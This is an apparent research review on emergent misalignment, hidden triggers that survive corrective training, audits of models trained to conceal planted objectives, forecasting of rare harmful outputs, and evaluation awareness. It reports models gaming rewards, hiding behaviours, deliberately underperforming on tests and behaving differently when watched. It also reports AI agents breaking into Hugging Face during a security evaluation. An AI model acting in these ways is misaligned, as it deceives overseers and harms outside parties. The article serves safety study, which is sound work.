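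The main alternative to the persona explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training and uncovers behaviour that was there before. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, as this view predicts, but they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

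The strongest evidence against erosion as the whole explanation comes from the OpenAI team. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If the effect came only from losing that safety training, fine-tuning should have affected this version much less. However, the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and losing that might matter too. The two explanations could both be partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant.

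Other researchers emphasise the intent implied by the data, or properties of the training process. Intent alone would not easily explain a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. According to Domingues and colleagues, the explanations make competing predictions, but each is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

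### Whether corrective training reverses it

Wang and colleagues found that brief retraining on good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may have been responding partly to the length of the answers.

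Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remained after much longer correction. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its answers to the standard questions were almost never misaligned. When a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, as in the insecure code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Correction had therefore removed most of the effect, but not all of it.

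Mixing good and bad training data hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% with the Python prompt. In a related experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

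The tester could guess this trigger from the data, but other triggers were harder to foresee. Some developers try to prevent emergent misalignment by adding a system prompt during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that training changes the model's general character less. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without a system prompt, the resulting models seemed far better aligned. When tested with a prompt that called the model a direct, honest assistant, they became misaligned again. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

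## Tests of whether a model's internals can forecast its behaviour

Forecasting a model's behaviour is a harder test of understanding than explaining it, because the researcher has to commit to an answer before seeing the outcome. Many internal signals fail this test because researchers found them in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could track the addition network's new ability only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and the OpenAI team found the toxic persona feature by starting from models it already knew to be misaligned. Other researchers have set up tests in which the people studying the internals don't know the answer beforehand. The better tests also measure how well someone could do just by questioning the model.

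### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams searched for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on a model of this kind. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

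Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the model, two on example conversations and two on invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. They then trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

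The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then wrote ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
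| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

In the three successful tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the same techniques were no better than chatting with the agent.

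The tools that used internals helped on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group, probably because a model that has learned from documents tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text.

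One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version, the agent found it in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight when a sparse autoencoder showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text completion. The agent also missed evidence from its tools. One model had learned to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

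A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. The models may also be easier to audit than one that became misaligned in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. An auditing agent without access to internals succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79). The Jacobian lens revealed less about planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality, which are arguably more realistic.

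### When a model's explanation is wrong

If a model will explain its behaviour when asked, a tool that reads its activations may reveal no more than asking would. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts about a case. Each model learned a random rule that used one to four of the facts. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in explanation.

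A language model saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one kind of additional evidence, and predicted its decisions on 90 other cases.

| Evidence | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
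| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Ten decisions, with a program that searches possible rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributes to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". It improved predictions by about four to six points, even when the model's explanation was false. The autoencoder and the circuit tracer did not reliably improve them. Asking the model worked best when it had learned to answer correctly, but someone auditing a suspect model would not know whether it had.

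The program in the last row makes the gain from using internals look smaller. It did not use the model's internals, but its designers had built in the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. With false explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.7% from relevance patching. The comparison is somewhat unfair to relevance patching, because an auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule. It does show that good assumptions about a model's behaviour can help as much as access to its activations.

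Zhong and colleagues also found that the relevance scores mostly depended on whether a fact was part of the rule, while scores from the logit lens depended much more on which fact it was, whatever its role in the decision. A model has to represent a car's colour to read the question, so finding "colour" in its activations doesn't show that colour affects the answer. When the rule used four facts, every method scored between about 57% and 61%, which is close to guessing.

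### Behaviour that nobody planted

Developers mostly want to predict behaviour that nobody planted in the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with the parameters "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the function's output range as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, which occurred in 26 of 30 attempts but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

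An AI agent ran thousands of these investigations on prompts from two sources, mostly real conversations. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim from the conversation alone, or with help from one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a model trained to answer questions about activations.

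None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the judge about as often as they helped.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from the audits to the kind of behaviour. A planted secret tends to show up in the activations as a concept that the prompt does not account for. Gemma's mistake was caused by a pair of words in the prompt itself, so a tool that reports "max", "min" and "range" adds no new information. The judge needed evidence that the names caused the error, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

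The test excluded tools that change activations, since using them is close to running the experiment whose result the judge has to predict. It also excluded circuits and weights, which might contain the causal links that activations lack. The negative result therefore applies only to reading activations.

Supporters often say these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers. Claude Opus guessed the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. The autoencoder may still have saved the original researchers time, but it wasn't the only way to come up with these explanations.

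A model might also be able to forecast its own behaviour, since it has its internal state available when it answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect the models' own responses, and both got better at it. But the researchers found no sign that models use private knowledge of their own internals to make these predictions. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model learned to predict the other about as well as the other learned to predict itself.

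### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Internals gave better forecasts when researchers already knew the mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find its mechanisms. One of their five tasks was the Mary and John task, in which the correct answer is the name that appears only once.

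The researchers' main method is a form of patching. Suppose the model has an internal value for the position of the repeated name, first or second. They take this value from the new prompt and insert it into several old prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the value represents the right position, the model should answer each old prompt with the name that position implies. If it often gives something else, the model probably didn't work out the position in the new prompt, and its answer there is probably wrong.

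Huang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One uses only the model's output and treats a high probability for the answer as a sign that it is correct. The other is a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt, without using knowledge of the mechanism. In the table, a score of 1 means that a method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

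| Task | Output probability | Probe | Patching the known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task, familiar prompts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mary and John task, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Whether a price is in a range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice questions, familiar format | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
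| Following instructions, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The output probability and the probe became much less reliable when the names or the currency changed, while patching held up better. Patching was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input, and its advantage was largest where researchers understood the mechanism well. It added little on the multiple-choice questions because they cover subjects from law to algebra and share only the mechanism for choosing an option.

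This is the clearest evidence that knowing a mechanism helps to predict behaviour, but the prediction is narrow. The method runs the model on the new prompt and then many more times on the old ones, so it needs more computation than getting the answer. It is still useful because a person who has the answer may not know whether it's right. The method also requires a mechanism that has already been found, and few behaviours of a frontier model have one.

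### Failures too rare to observe

A developer can test a model on thousands of prompts before release, but users may send it billions. If a harmful answer comes up on average once in a million replies, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, while a million replies have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare harmful answers by extrapolation. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then extrapolate from how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

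Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^−8 probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will have 10^−1. A test of 1,000 prompts in which none worked more than one time in 10,000 would therefore imply that a deployment 100 times larger will include a prompt that works one time in ten. The researchers found that this pattern often holds approximately, and they fit it to the ten highest probabilities in a test.

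They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability that the model gives any useful answer. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompt as the testers.

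The second assumption may matter more. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method usually overestimates the failure rate, which is the safer mistake. But the overestimate shrinks if the test prompts leave out a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied would pose this problem, because they misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data.

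In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a method that uses a model's internals. They recorded activations just before the model's last step, split them into parts that seemed unrelated, and assumed that the parts vary independently. A thousand recorded values for each of two parts can then be combined in a million ways, so the method can estimate the probability of an output that never occurred in the thousand runs. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output, and correcting for how unlikely those inputs are, worked better in their tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also treats activations as a probability space, but samples the rare region adaptively.

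In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a Goodfire post from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of a rare failure by using a second model in which the failure is common. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the internal direction that makes it refuse requests. They blended the two models' scores at each token and measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request. As the original model's share increased, this rate fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the blend complies 10% of the time when the original has a 60% share, and 1% of the time at 80%, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1% for the original alone.

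The figure of 30 comes from a test on harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The researchers tried to tell which of these prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, and their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. This doesn't mean that its estimates of the failure rate are 30 times more accurate, and the evidence comes from one small model. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and might not hold elsewhere.

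The two models may also fail in different ways. A commenter on the post imagined a model that insults users with one word once in 100,000 replies and with another once in a million. The less safe version uses only the second word. Blending the two would make the second insult more common but miss the first, so the forecast would be about ten times too low. The method uses the model's internals only to find and remove the refusal direction, and the forecast is based on output scores alone.

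### Evaluation awareness

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests. This may be false if the model treats its situation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial. Detecting awareness that it doesn't write down requires other evidence. Researchers can look for concepts such as "fake" in the activations, then suppress them to see whether the behaviour changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Goodfire's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (June 2026) uses output scores instead.

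Developers now include evidence from model internals in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Mythos 5 (June 2026) use interpretability tools to look for unwritten evaluation awareness, reasoning about how a grader will score an answer, and unwritten negative emotions. Most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. These caveats are reasonable because nobody can edit a prompt to remove an unwritten suspicion without changing anything else.

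Karvonen and colleagues regard their negative result as a bad sign for these harder cases. But a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested resembles a planted secret in that the word "fake" usually doesn't appear in the prompt. The tools may therefore be better at detecting evaluation awareness than at explaining Gemma's mistake, although detecting this awareness would not show that it caused the behaviour.

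Models can also respond to a test in ways that no one thought to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not anticipated this, and it identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The investigations mainly examined what the agents did and wrote, which investigators can learn from records without reading activations.

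### The goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal of interpretability reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The audits come closest to measuring progress towards this goal. In AuditBench, the best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, found 58% of the planted behaviours. Honesty steering produced many false alarms, which a reliable detector would also need to avoid. These results come from an automated auditor with a limited budget, so they probably underestimate what a skilled team could do with the same tools.

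Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or only its responses, is likely to detect deception with high reliability. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues also support using interpretability, because the usual safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against a model that deceives its testers.

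An extra safeguard helps only if it catches problems that the others miss. Two checks that each miss one problem in five will together miss one in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but still one in five if they miss the same problems. The examples that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail give little sign that internal tools catch what other methods miss. The questioning tools found the scepticism about regulation more often than the autoencoder did, and user sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which none of the internal tools helped to find. But in these tests the planted behaviour affected the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Internal tools would have more to add for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but researchers have few such models whose hidden behaviour is already known.
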